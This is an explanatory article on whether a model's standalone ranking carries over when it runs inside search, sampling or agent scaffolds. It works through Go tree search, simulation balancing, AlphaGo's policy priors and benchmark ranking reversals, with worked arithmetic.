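# Does a Model's Standalone Strength Predict Its Strength Inside Search and Sampling Scaffolds?

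## Models, scaffolds and what it means for a ranking to carry over

DeepMind's researchers trained two neural networks to choose moves for AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional Go player at the full-sized game without a handicap. One network won more than 80 percent of its games against the other, but Silver, Huang and colleagues reported in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) that AlphaGo played better when its search used the losing network.

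The same question arises for any learned model. Developers and buyers mostly compare models alone, with one move per position or one answer per question, and then use the chosen model inside a larger procedure, such as a game engine that looks ahead, a program that draws fifty answers and keeps one, or an agent that runs commands on a computer. The model that does better alone is often the better component too, and then the standalone test is enough. When it is not the better component, someone who picks from a table of standalone scores ends up with the weaker system.

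### Policies, values and scaffolds

A *policy* is a model that assigns a probability to each available option. In Go the options are the legal moves, and Silver and colleagues write p(a|s) for the probability of move a in position s. A language model is also a policy. Its options are tokens, the word fragments it builds text from, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

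A *value estimate* is a number that predicts the outcome from a position or a partial answer. The value of position s under policy p is the expected result of the game if both players choose all their remaining moves from p. The value under perfect play would be more useful to a player, but programmers approximate it because Go offers about 250 moves per turn for about 150 turns, which makes far too many lines to check.

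A *scaffold* is any procedure around a model that decides how often to call it and what to do with its outputs. This definition includes tree search and repeated sampling, whether the model is a game network or a language model. Some writers say "harness" instead of "scaffold". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "scaffold" more narrowly, for added software that lets a general-purpose model plan ahead, pursue goals and interact with the world. It also distinguishes an AI model, such as GPT-5, from an AI system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts.

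*Standalone strength* is how well a model does when its output is used directly, with no search, resampling or tools. In a game, a policy outputs probabilities, so even standalone play needs a rule to turn them into a move. The rule can be to take the most probable move or to draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, as Silver and colleagues did in the match between their two networks. Standalone use is therefore best thought of as the simplest scaffold, with one call and no selection. For example, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes how the chess engine Leela Chess Zero plays its network's top move when its search budget is a single position.

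### One iteration of tree search

*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) is the scaffold around AlphaGo's and Leela's networks. It builds a tree in which each node is a position and each branch is a move, repeating four steps many times before the program plays a move.

1. *Selection.* Starting from the current position, the search follows the tree downwards, taking at each position the move with the highest selection score, until it reaches a leaf, a position at the edge of the tree.
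2. *Expansion.* The search adds the leaf's legal moves to the tree. A policy supplies a probability for each of them, and the search stores these probabilities as the *prior*.
3. *Evaluation.* The search estimates how good the leaf is. A value network can do this in one pass. Alternatively, a fast *simulation policy* plays both sides to the end of the game and the search records who won, a procedure known as a rollout or playout. AlphaGo did both and gave the two results equal weight.
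4. *Backup.* The search carries the estimate back up the path it came down. Every move on the path gains one visit, and its average evaluation shifts to include the new result.

When the budget runs out, the program plays the most-visited move from the current position. Choosing the move with the highest average would be riskier, since a high average can come from only a few visits.

The selection score decides where all this effort goes. At each position s the search takes the move a that maximises

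Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average evaluation from all earlier iterations that passed through the move. P(s,a) is the prior. N(s) counts visits to the position, and N(s,a) counts visits to this move. The constant c sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The rule is called PUCT. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy favours but the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as visits to the move increase. An older rule, UCB1, has no prior. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) points out that its bonus also grows more slowly with the total number of visits.

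For example, suppose c = 1 and a position has 100 visits. One move has a prior of 0.6, 80 visits and an average of 0.50, so its score is 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.57. Another has a prior of 0.1, 4 visits and an average of 0.45, so its score is 0.45 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.65. The search visits the second move next, although its average is lower. If the policy had given that move a prior of 0.01, its score would have been 0.47 and the search would not have chosen it next.

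### Sampling, agents and how to keep score

*From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys scaffolds for language models, which are programs that treat the model as a black box and call it many times. A *sampling scaffold* draws many answers and selects among them. For instance, it generates several solutions to a maths problem and returns the most common final answer.

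An *agent scaffold* calls the model in a loop and gives it tools and some memory of what has happened. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, lists tool use, memory, retries and the flow of execution as the things this software controls. The basic agent in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the evaluation organisation METR, uses a very simple scaffold. The model writes one command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a usage limit.

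For questions with right answers, the usual standalone score is *pass@1*, the chance that a single attempt is correct. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. It therefore describes a scaffold with a perfect selector, one that always picks a correct attempt if there is one. That is realistic when a proof checker or software tests can judge each answer, and optimistic otherwise.

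Games need a different measure, because a player's results depend on the opponent. On the *Elo* scale, a given difference in points between two players corresponds to the same expected score anywhere on the scale. A lead of 230 points, for example, means an expected score of about 79 percent. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and two ratings are comparable only if they come from the same pool of opponents. Sandmann and colleagues entered Leela's network, without search, on the chess site Lichess, where it got a rating of 2,306 in the fastest games and 2,099 in slightly slower ones.

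### Levels, gaps and order

S(m,c) is the score of model m in scaffold c, and c₀ is standalone use. If model A is better than model B alone, then S(A,c₀) > S(B,c₀). This ranking carries over to scaffold c if S(A,c) > S(B,c). If S(A,c) < S(B,c), there is a *ranking reversal*. Both models must run in the same scaffold, with the same number of calls or the same computing budget, depending on which the comparison holds fixed. The definition also applies between two scaffolds if neither is standalone use.

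S could also measure something other than capability, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and people extend those standalone results to agents too. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "scaffold-generalization" for the assumption that one can infer an agent's behaviour from the bare model's responses. It calls the assumption strong and unsubstantiated, but says that its evidence is preliminary and the question is still open.

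Now let L(m) = S(m,c) − S(m,c₀) be the lift that the scaffold gives to model m. Then

S(A,c) − S(B,c) = [S(A,c₀) − S(B,c₀)] + [L(A) − L(B)]

The first bracket is A's lead without a scaffold. The second is the difference in lift, which statisticians call the interaction between model and scaffold. The order flips exactly when B's lift exceeds A's by more than A's original lead. Some invented percentages show how much can change without the order flipping.

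| | Model A | Model B | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone | 60 | 50 | |
| Scaffold 1 | 70 | 60 | levels |
| Scaffold 2 | 70 | 67 | levels and gap |
| Scaffold 3 | 70 | 76 | levels, gap and order |

People often treat these three changes as one. A rise in *levels* under a scaffold is the easiest to show and the least informative about rankings. Search is the standard example. *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2019) estimates that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, gained about 2,000 Elo points from tree search compared with using the same network's policy alone. That gain concerns a single network, so it cannot show which of two networks to use in the search.

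Claims about gaps between models depend on the scale. If model A goes from 90 to 95 percent and model B from 50 to 70, B has gained more points, but A has halved its errors while B has cut them by only two fifths. Whether the scaffold helped B more therefore depends partly on whether we compare points gained or the share of errors removed. The order of the models doesn't depend on this choice, because any measure that rises with the score ranks them the same way.

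All three changes appear in a small experiment in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), which tested three language models in four agent scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. The same model's level varied by as much as four tasks between scaffolds, and one scaffold was the worst for all three models. Claude Sonnet led Claude Haiku by one task in three of the scaffolds and by three tasks in the fourth. GPT-4o finished one task ahead of Haiku in one scaffold, where it tied with Sonnet, and one task behind Haiku in another. This is a reversal by the definition above, but each lead was only one task, and with 15 tasks chance alone could easily produce such a reversal.

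The same caution applies to much larger tests. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared neighbouring entries in the top thirty of the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. They found no statistically significant difference in any of the 29 pairs. If two such neighbours trade places under a new scaffold, the change may be noise. A reversal is convincing only if the lead in each ranking is larger than the noise.

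### Why the test needs several models and several scaffolds

Running one model in ten scaffolds shows only how that model's score varies. If ten models are run in one scaffold, they can be ranked, but there is no second ranking to compare with the first. Leaderboards often do something worse and compare model A in one team's scaffold with model B in another's, so the effects of model and scaffold on the scores can't be separated. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a controlled comparison on a benchmark of assistant tasks, calls such a comparison "close to uninterpretable".

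Showing a reversal requires results for at least two models, each run in the same two scaffolds. Such sets are rare in public data. Liu and colleagues reconstructed the model and scaffold behind SWE-bench Verified entries and found 30 models and 34 scaffolds, but only 55 of the roughly 1,000 possible combinations. These allowed nine tests for interaction between model and scaffold, six of which stayed significant after correction for multiple testing. Because the entries came from different teams at different times, these results are associations and do not isolate the scaffold's effect.

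In two of those six results, a pair of scaffolds trades places when the model changes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o. This does not imply that the models also trade places, even though the interaction is the same number whether one compares scaffolds or models. If model A scores 70 in scaffold X and 60 in Y, while model B scores 40 in X and 50 in Y, then each model has a different best scaffold, but A still scores higher in both.

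A scaffold effect that shifts every model's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged, so only an interaction, where a scaffold helps some models more than others, can change the order (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fits a statistical model to nearly 30,000 agent runs on nine benchmarks to estimate how far two scaffolds agree on the order of the same models on the same tasks, with 1 as full agreement. The estimates range from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, a test of web navigation, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published computational research. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and the lowest estimate has an interval from almost zero to 0.577, so the spread between benchmarks is better established than any single value. On Online Mind2Web, an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability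 of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153, because the uncertainty comes from having tried so few scaffolds.

Ndzomga tested whether a subset of a benchmark's tasks can stand in for all of them when ranking agents, each a model together with its scaffold. Across eight benchmarks, the subset still predicted the order of agents well in scaffolds that had played no part in choosing it, while predictions of the actual scores got much worse. Ranks therefore seem to be more reliably predicted than scores, but the results don't show whether two models would keep their order if both moved to a new scaffold.

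### The jobs a model can do

Whether a ranking carries over depends on which of the model's outputs the scaffold uses and how it uses them. A standalone test grades a single output. A tree search that uses the model to simulate play has it play both sides to the end of the game and keeps only the average result. If the model proposes moves, the search uses its full probability distribution, including the probabilities of moves the model would almost never play on its own. If the model evaluates positions, the search uses only its numerical score. A sampling scaffold draws many candidate answers from the model, and one good answer in a hundred may be enough if something can identify it. An agent scaffold runs the model in a loop, so each output changes the next input, and an early mistake stays in the record, where the model may notice it or build on it.

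## Why a stronger simulation policy can weaken a search

A search uses only the results of the games its simulation policy plays, not the moves themselves. Better moves therefore help only if they make the average result more accurate, and Go programmers found in the 2000s that better moves can make it less accurate.

### What an average of simulated games measures

If Black wins 620 of 1,000 games simulated from a position, the position counts as 0.62 for Black. The policy has to choose its moves partly at random, because otherwise all 1,000 games would be the same.

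The first competitive Go programs to use this method chose their moves at random, except that they never played inside an eye, an enclosed empty point that helps protect stones from capture. This works surprisingly, given that one misplaced stone can decide a game. Gelly and Silver (2011), in *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go*, suggest that random play works because it produces a wide range of continuations, which reflects how uncertain the outcome is. A policy with no randomness produces only one continuation, so the estimate is misleading if that continuation is unrealistic.

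The error of an average over N simulated games has two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance / N

The variance comes from chance, and simulating more games reduces its effect. When each side wins about half the time, the standard error of the estimated win rate is 5 percentage points after 100 games and half a point after 10,000. The bias is the gap between the policy's long-run average and the value under perfect play. It stays the same however many games the program simulates.

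Suppose a policy attacks groups of stones well but defends them badly. The side with the weaker group will then lose it in most simulated games, even where a simple reply would save it, so the search will avoid sound positions. A policy that attacks and defends equally badly plays worse, but some of its mistakes favour Black and others favour White, so the average may still be about right. This reasoning supports the advice Fotland (2015) gave in *AMAF/RAVE + heavy playouts*, a thread on a mailing list for Go programmers, that anyone who adds knowledge to simulations should add both the attacking and the defending moves for a situation.

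Tree search repairs some of the damage, because inside the tree the program picks moves by comparing their results. With unlimited simulations, the values in the tree converge on those of perfect play, but real programs stop long before that. *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search* tested ten leading Go programs from 2012 and 2013 on positions that included seki, a standoff in which neither side can capture the other. A few of the best programs apparently got most of the positions right in their simulations, but the positions were difficult to solve by searching the whole board.

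### A learned policy against four simple rules

In *Combining Online and Offline Knowledge in UCT*, Gelly and Silver (2007) worked with MoGo, then the strongest 9×9 Go program. MoGo used UCT, which is tree search with the UCB1 selection rule, and a handcrafted simulation policy with four rules. If the opponent's last move left some stones one move from capture, the policy played a move to save them. Otherwise, it looked for a few simple patterns around that last move. If none matched, it captured stones if it could, and otherwise played at random.

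Gelly and Silver wanted to replace these rules with a learned policy. They tried RLGO, a value function that adds up weights for small patterns of stones and turns the total into a probability of winning. It had learned the weights by playing against itself. They turned it into a policy by taking the move with the highest value and adding some randomness, which they did in three different ways.

In direct play, the learned RLGO policies were far stronger than both random play and MoGo's rules. Gelly and Silver played 6,000 games between each pair of policies, and the RLGO policies won by a margin of over 90 percent when they had little or no added randomness.

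They then measured how well each policy evaluated 200 positions that had been labelled by hand with the correct value. They simulated 1,000 games from each position and computed the mean squared difference between the average result and the label. With a suitable amount of randomness, the RLGO policies were more accurate than random play, but they were never close to as accurate as MoGo's rules. To check whether RLGO just happened to play badly in these positions, Gelly and Silver ran the tournament again from them, and the policies' relative strengths stayed about the same.

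Finally, they put the policies into the complete search, with 5,000 simulations per move, and played several thousand games against GnuGo, a conventional Go program, on its lowest setting.

| Simulation policy | Wins against GnuGo | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.88% | 0.42 |
| RLGO with added noise | 9.38% | 1.9 |
| MoGo's handcrafted rules | 48.62% | 1.1 |

The ranking reversed: the policy that easily won the direct games did about 39 percentage points worse in the search. Gelly and Silver describe the learned policy as an improvement on random play, but the half-point difference is well within the standard error, so the match results do not establish an improvement.

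Fixing the number of simulations also favored the learned policy. On the same computer, the search ran 4,300 games per second with MoGo's rules and 150 with RLGO. With equal time per move, the search would have run about one twenty-ninth as many simulations with the learned policy.

RLGO did worse than MoGo's handcrafted rules in the simulations, but it helped the same program in the search tree. A search has no results yet for a move it has just added to the tree, so Gelly and Silver used RLGO's value as a starting estimate. MoGo's rules still played out the simulations. With 3,000 simulations per move against a stronger setting of GnuGo, this raised the winning rate from 60 to 69 percent. They also tried starting values built from MoGo's rules, but RLGO's were better.

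A likely reason is that errors in the starting estimate do less harm than errors in the simulation policy. The starting estimate worked best when it had the weight of about 50 simulations, so simulation results soon outweighed it if it was wrong, while a bias in the simulation policy affects every result. RLGO's speed also mattered less for the starting estimate, since the program used RLGO only once for each new move in the tree and still ran 3,600 games per second.

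Gelly and Silver could not say exactly what was wrong with RLGO's simulations. They suggested that every policy is biased towards its own particular set of games, and that the estimate is less accurate when those games are skewed towards an unlikely outcome.

### Strength and balance

Silver and Tesauro (2009), in *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing*, turned this suggestion into mathematics. Let V*(s) be the value of position s when both sides play perfectly. A perfect move leaves V* unchanged, and a mistake shifts it in the opponent's favour. The error of the move at time t is

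δₜ = V*(sₜ₊₁) − V*(sₜ)

Their measure of *strength*, J, is the expected squared error of one move. *Imbalance*, B, is the square of the expected total error over the rest of the game. For a game that starts at position s₀ and ends after T moves,

J = E[δₜ²]

B = (E[δ₀ + δ₁ + … + δ_T₋₁])²

and both are then averaged over the positions that the search evaluates. Despite the name of the measure, a lower J means a stronger policy. Every mistake raises J, because squaring removes the sign. In B the errors keep their signs while they are added up, so Black's mistakes can cancel White's.

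Imbalance turns out to be exactly the squared bias of the simulations. Written out, the total error is

(V*(s₁) − V*(s₀)) + (V*(s₂) − V*(s₁)) + … + (V*(s_T) − V*(s_T₋₁))

Every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, which leaves V*(s_T) − V*(s₀). The game is over at s_T, so V*(s_T) is the result, z. The expected total error is therefore the bias, E[z] − V*(s₀), which is the average simulated result minus the true value. B is the square of this bias. With enough simulations to make the variance negligible, B determines the accuracy of the evaluation and J has no separate effect.

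Silver and Tesauro illustrated the difference with an artificial game in which each player makes 50 moves, starting from a position worth 0. Each move costs the player who makes it a random amount of value. They compared two pairs of players over 30 simulations. The spreads in the table follow from their choice of an exponential distribution for the errors, since its standard deviation equals its mean.

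| | Strong but unbalanced | Weak but balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error per move, by player | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Total each player gives away | 5 and 10 | 25 and 25 |
| Average final score (true value 0) | 5 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of one simulation | 1.6 | 5 |
| Typical error of one simulation | 5.2 | 5 |
| Typical error of the average of 30 | 5.0 | 0.9 |

The weak players make errors several times as large as the strong players do, and a single game between them gives almost no information about the starting position. A single game between the strong players is no more accurate, because it drifts about 5 points towards the better of the two. But averaging over many games removes most of the weak players' error and almost none of the strong players'.

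In the artificial game, the two players have different error rates. A real simulation policy chooses the moves for both sides, but it can still be unbalanced because the sides face different problems in most positions. For example, one side may have to defend where the other attacks.

### Training for balance

If balance is what matters, a programmer can train for it directly. Silver and Tesauro did this for Go on 5×5 and 6×6 boards and compared the results with policies trained for strength. One of those policies learned to imitate expert moves, and another used reinforcement learning to win as many games as possible. All the learned policies had the same form, with 107 adjustable weights for tiny patterns of stones, so they differed mainly in their training goal.

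The new method, *simulation balancing*, needs a set of positions and a good estimate of each one's value, which came from deep searches by the Go program Fuego. For each position, the algorithm simulates a batch of games and compares the average result with Fuego's value. If Black wins too rarely, it changes the weights to make Black win more often, by an amount proportional to the gap. It finds the direction of that change from a second batch of games, because using one batch for both steps would distort the update. The updates aim only to bring the average result closer to Fuego's value and never reward a move for being good.

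Silver and Tesauro tested the balanced policies on 1,000 new positions and found less than half the mean squared error of random play. The evaluation error of the policy trained by reinforcement learning, however, fell for about the first 20,000 training games and then rose, which they attributed to the policy becoming too deterministic. They therefore kept two versions, one from the end of training and one from the point of lowest error.

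Every policy then played in a tournament in two ways. In direct play, the policy chose the moves itself. In search, the program used the policy to simulate 100 games after each legal move and played the move with the most wins. The ratings are in Elo points, with direct random play set at 0.

| Policy | 5×5 direct | 5×5 in search | 6×6 direct | 6×6 in search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 1031 | 0 | 970 |
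| Imitation of expert moves | 671 | 1107 | 569 | 1047 |
| Reinforcement learning, lowest error | 816 | 1234 | 531 | 1104 |
| Reinforcement learning, full training | 947 | 1159 | 850 | 1023 |
| Simulation balancing | 719 | 1367 | 658 | 1301 |
| Fuego's handcrafted policy | 356 | 689 | 374 | 785 |

On the 5×5 board, the fully trained reinforcement-learning policy was 228 points stronger than the balanced policy in direct play but 208 points weaker in search. Search added 648 points to the balanced policy's strength and only 212 to the reinforcement-learning policy's. Each player played at least 5,000 games, so chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

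The comparison is not entirely even, because simulation balancing had access to Fuego's evaluations and reinforcement learning did not. Comparing the two versions of the reinforcement-learning policy avoids this problem. On the 6×6 board, more training raised the policy's direct rating from 531 to 850 but lowered its rating in search from 1104 to 1023, so a developer who tracked only direct play would have chosen the version that was weaker in search.

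Fuego's handcrafted policy did even worse. On the 5×5 board, it was 356 points stronger than random play on its own but 342 points weaker than random play as a simulation policy. Its patterns were designed for larger boards, which Silver and Tesauro suggest explains the poor result.

Stronger policies still did better in search in some comparisons. All the policies that Silver and Tesauro trained beat random play both directly and in search. On the 5×5 board, the early version of the reinforcement-learning policy also beat the imitation policy in both. Among the strongest policies, the ranking in direct play no longer matched the ranking in search, and further gains in direct play came with a loss of balance.

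### Balancing a competitive program

These experiments used tiny boards and a search with no tree. Anderson failed to reproduce the benefit on a 9×9 board, possibly because of bugs. *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing in Practice* (Huang, Coulom and Lin, 2010) showed the benefit on that board with Erica, a competitive program that used full tree search.

Erica's existing simulation policy had learned to imitate strong players from 1.4 million positions in 150,000 game records. For the balanced version, Huang and colleagues used only 5,000 positions from Erica's games against itself and had Erica evaluate each one with 100,000 simulations, so the method no longer needed a stronger program to evaluate them. Against Fuego, with 3,000 simulations per move on both sides, Erica won 68.9 percent of 1,000 games with the old policy and 77.9 percent with the balanced one.

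Huang and colleagues ran each of their many training settings only once, and 77.9 percent is among their best results, so it probably overstates the gain a little. The improvement itself looks solid, because in the three most successful settings every measurement between 40 and 200 passes through the training data was above 70 percent.

The balanced policy's weights made it play certain captures far more predictably than the imitation policy did. Huang and colleagues suggest that a strong human sometimes has a subtle alternative to an obvious capture, but that a simulation can't follow it up and gives a better estimate if it just captures. The balanced policy also favoured some shapes that any good player would call ugly. It ranked one of them 34th out of about 2,000 patterns, while the imitation policy ranked it 1,975th. These moves may help the simulations settle correctly which groups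 live and which die, though Huang and colleagues call their readings of individual patterns speculative.

They did not play the two simulation policies against each other without search. Their result therefore shows that training for balance helped, but not that the ranking reversed as it did on the smaller boards.

The gain also depended on the setting. Against GNU Go, with 300 simulations per move, the winning rate was 59.3 percent with the imitation policy and 62.6 percent with the balanced policy, a difference small enough to be chance. On the full 19×19 board, the imitation policy won 42.0 percent of games against GNU Go, while the balanced policy, which had learned on the 9×9 board, won 33.2 percent. Multiplying the balanced policy's weight for playing next to the previous move by 4.46, to allow for the bigger board, raised its winning rate to 41.2 percent, so most of its deficit came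 from the mismatch between boards. But six years later, *Monte-Carlo simulation balancing revisited* (2016) still described balancing as a failure on boards of that size, where imitation remained the usual choice, and proposed improvements to the algorithm.

### Can a simpler test predict a good simulation policy?

Measuring imbalance requires the true values of many positions, which take a lot of computation to estimate. In *Analyzing Simulations in Monte Carlo Tree Search for the Game of Go*, Fernando and Müller (2013) looked for a simpler measure, starting with blunders, which are mistakes that turn a won game into a lost one. Each blunder switches the winner, so a simulation with an even number of blunders ends with the right winner. A policy that usually makes an even number should therefore work well in a search.

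Researchers at the University of Alberta tested this by switching off parts of Fuego's simulation policy one at a time. Each version played 100 games against itself, and a full search evaluated every position to identify the blunders. Each version also served as the simulation policy for a full search that played 2,000 games against standard Fuego.

The blunder counts did not predict strength in search. The clearest counterexample was the version without the rule for defending stones that are one move from capture. It had an even number of blunders in 85 of 100 games, the highest share of any version, compared with 72 for the standard policy. Yet it was the weakest in search, winning 18.2 percent of its games.

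Fernando and Müller found part of the explanation in positions where one point on the board is vital for both sides. If the policy can't recognise that point, Black and White take turns missing it, and each miss counts as a blunder. Whether the total number of blunders is even or odd depends on how many other moves could distract the players. Another problem was that games from an empty board lead to different positions from those at the edge of a search tree.

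They next estimated the average number of points a policy loses per move, using nearly 57,000 positions from games between programs. Policies that lost fewer points tended to do better in search, especially when random play was compared with random play plus one rule. Random play lost 7.48 points per move, for example, and adding Fuego's weighted patterns cut this to 4.97. In search, the version with patterns won 76 percent of its games against random simulations.

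Point loss is a measure of strength, so this is evidence that standalone strength carries over to search when the differences are large. Point loss predicted search results much less well between similar policies. Fuego's policy lost 4.81 points per move without the defensive rule and 4.73 without the weighted patterns, but in search against standard Fuego, the first version won 18.2 percent of games and the second won 46.4 percent. Fernando and Müller left measuring imbalance over pairs of moves for future work, so their results are stronger evidence against blunder-counting than against the theory of balance.

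Balance is also a stricter condition than a search needs. A search will choose the best move even with badly wrong values if they rank the moves correctly, so a bias matters only if it affects some moves more than others. *An Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (James, Konidaris and Rosman, 2017) gives the example of a walker on a line who has to reach the right-hand end in as few steps as possible. If the line has ten steps, the best route from the left-hand end takes 10 and a random walk takes 110 on average. Random simulations overestimate that distance by a factor of eleven, but they still rate a step to the right above a step to the left everywhere along the line.

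James and colleagues also tested policies with different biases in artificial game trees, allowing 30 simulations per move. Policies that concentrated on the right move did best, while those that concentrated on a wrong move did worst, leading the search to the correct move less often than random simulations did. Adding randomness to a biased policy moved its results back towards those of random play. The trees had only one player, so an opponent's errors could not cancel the bias, and the bias was the same throughout each tree. Real games are more complicated, but the experiment suggests that an improvement in average play is risky if it also makes the policy more confident in its mistakes.

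### How general the reversal is

A perfect policy makes no errors, so it is also perfectly balanced. Strength also limits bias, because the total error can't exceed the number of moves times the average size of an error. In the artificial game, this limit is 15 points for the strong players and 50 for the weak ones, while the actual biases were 5 and 0. A stronger policy thus has a smaller maximum bias, but the weaker one may still be more accurate when the stronger one's bias is below that maximum. As policies approach perfection or games get shorter, the limit falls, and so does the amount by which a weaker policy can be more accurate.

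The policies in the Go experiments were simple, fast and far from perfect. They mostly added up weights for small patterns, and the clearest reversals come from boards of 9×9 or smaller. The same thing may not happen with every strong model or in every game. Go may even be unusual. Cazenave's *Playout Policy Adaptation for Games* compared simulation policies learned during play with random simulations in ten games. The learned policies did better in most of them, but notably not in Go or the related game Nogo.

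The strongest Go and chess programs largely avoid this problem because they no longer use simulated games. AlphaGo averaged the results of simulated games with a value network's estimate, but AlphaGo Zero and Leela Chess Zero play no games to the end and rely on their networks to value each new position. Simulations remain useful in general game playing, where a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and may have no trained network for it. Because researchers still had little idea which variants of tree search suit which games, Soemers, Bams and colleagues (2024) collected 268,386 plays by 61 programs across 1,494 games in *Towards a Characterisation of Monte-Carlo Tree Search Performance in Different Games*.

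## How the move prior decides what a search considers

A program that no longer plays simulated games to the end still needs a policy, because a search can examine only a few of the legal moves in a Go position closely, and the prior determines which ones it examines first. When a program plays directly from a policy, the policy's first choice has to be good, but a search can recover from a bad first choice if a better move has enough probability to get a visit. A policy can therefore work well in one role and not the other, just as RLGO made MoGo's simulations worse but improved its tree search.

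### AlphaGo's two policy networks

AlphaGo's two policy networks had the same structure but different training. The first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions, and it predicted 57 percent of moves correctly in games it had not seen. The second started from the first one's weights and spent a day playing against earlier versions of itself, adjusting the weights to win more games. It beat the first network in more than 80 percent of games. Without any search, it won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program at the time, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

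Silver and colleagues nevertheless found that AlphaGo performed better with the imitation network as its prior. They write that this is "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", while reinforcement learning optimises for the single best move, but they did not test this explanation. The size of the imitation network's advantage is unknown because the article, including its methods and extended tables, gives no win rate or rating difference for the comparison.

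The search settings might explain the result. A sharper prior may need a different exploration constant, and Silver and colleagues do not report whether they retuned the search for the reinforcement-learning network. Speed can't explain it, because the two networks have the same structure and take the same time to evaluate a position.

A stronger policy is usually a better prior when the training goal stays the same. Silver and colleagues trained versions of the imitation network that received less information about the board. They played each one against the full version, first directly and then as the prior in AlphaGo's search. Every version took 4.8 milliseconds per position.

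| Input features | Human moves predicted | Wins in direct play | Wins as AlphaGo's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 47.6% | 25% | 15% |
| 12 | 54.7% | 30% | 34% |
| 20 | 54.7% | 38% | 40% |
| 48 (full version) | 55.4% | 50% | 50% |

The order is the same in both columns. AlphaGo's rating fell from 2,890 to 2,077 when Silver and colleagues replaced the network's probabilities with those of a simple, much weaker policy based on small patterns of stones. The reversal between the two main networks therefore seems to come from what reinforcement learning did to the probabilities, and the selection formula shows how that could happen.

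### How long a search can overlook the right move

In the selection formula, the prior P affects only the bonus, c · P · √N / (1 + n), where N is the number of visits to the position and n is the number of visits to the move.

In an example position with two moves and c set to 1.5, the policy strongly favours the wrong move and gives the right one a small prior, P. An unvisited move has no average value yet, so the program has to assign it an initial value. Here that value is 0.1 below the favourite's average, and that average stays constant.

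At first every simulation goes to the favourite. After N simulations, the favourite has N visits and the right move has none, so the right move gets its first visit once

c · P · √N > 0.1 + c · (1 − P) · √N / (1 + N)

The left side is the right move's bonus. The right side is the favourite's lead in value plus what remains of its own bonus.

If P is 0.05, then after 25 simulations the left side is 1.5 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.375 and the right side is 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.95 × 5/26 = 0.374, so the next simulation goes to the correct move. If P is 0.001, the left side is only 0.0015 × √N, and it overtakes the right side after roughly 6,300 simulations, when both are about 0.119. Making the prior 50 times smaller therefore means the search runs about 250 times as many simulations before it tries the correct move.

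The wait grows this fast because the bonus rises only with the square root of N. When the prior is very small, the favourite's bonus hardly matters and the condition is close to N > (0.1 / cP)², so halving the prior makes the wait about four times as long.

The first visit to the right move doesn't immediately change the program's choice, because the program plays the most-visited move. Suppose that visit shows that the right move is worth 0.1 more than the favourite. With a prior of 0.001, the favourite is already 6,300 visits ahead. The search then sends every simulation to the right move, and the program's choice changes after about 12,600 simulations in total. With a prior of 0.05, it changes after about 725.

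These differences matter at realistic budgets. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) used 800 simulations per move for its programs that play the board game Hex. In the example, that would be just enough for the search to choose the right move if its prior were 0.05. If its prior were 0.001, the search would never visit it and would return the policy's mistake.

In its match against the European champion, AlphaGo extended the search whenever the most-visited move differed from the highest-valued move. This partial safeguard helps after the search first visits a better move but before it switches to that move. Until that first visit, the search has produced no evidence that anything is wrong.

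The wait also depends on the value that the program assumes for unvisited moves. Some programs use the average value of the current position. According to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, uses a lower value, and the reduction grows to as much as 0.2 as the visited moves account for more of the prior. With a gap of 0.2 in the example, the first visit would come after about 35 simulations for the larger prior and about 19,700 for the smaller one. Lowering the assumed value thus delays the first visit much more when the prior is overconfident than when it is broad.

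The same rule applies at every position in the tree, so a winning combination that needs two unlikely moves is harder to find than one that needs a single unlikely move. The search can't consider the second move until it has tried the first. Even then, only visits to the position where the second move is available count toward trying it, and most simulations never reach that position.

### When the prior is too flat

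A prior can also fail by ruling out too few moves. Suppose a Go policy gives each of 250 moves the same prior, 0.004, and the moves look about equally good at first. An unvisited move has a larger bonus than a visited one, so each of the first 250 simulations goes to a different move.

The number of possible move sequences multiplies with depth. If each position has 250 options, there are 62,500 sequences of two moves, and a search with 1,000 simulations can examine fewer than 2 percent of them. If the prior concentrates on five moves at each position, only 625 sequences of four moves remain to consider, and 1,000 simulations could cover them all. Anthony and colleagues describe this as the purpose of a prior in games with many moves, since discounting weak moves reduces the effective number of options.

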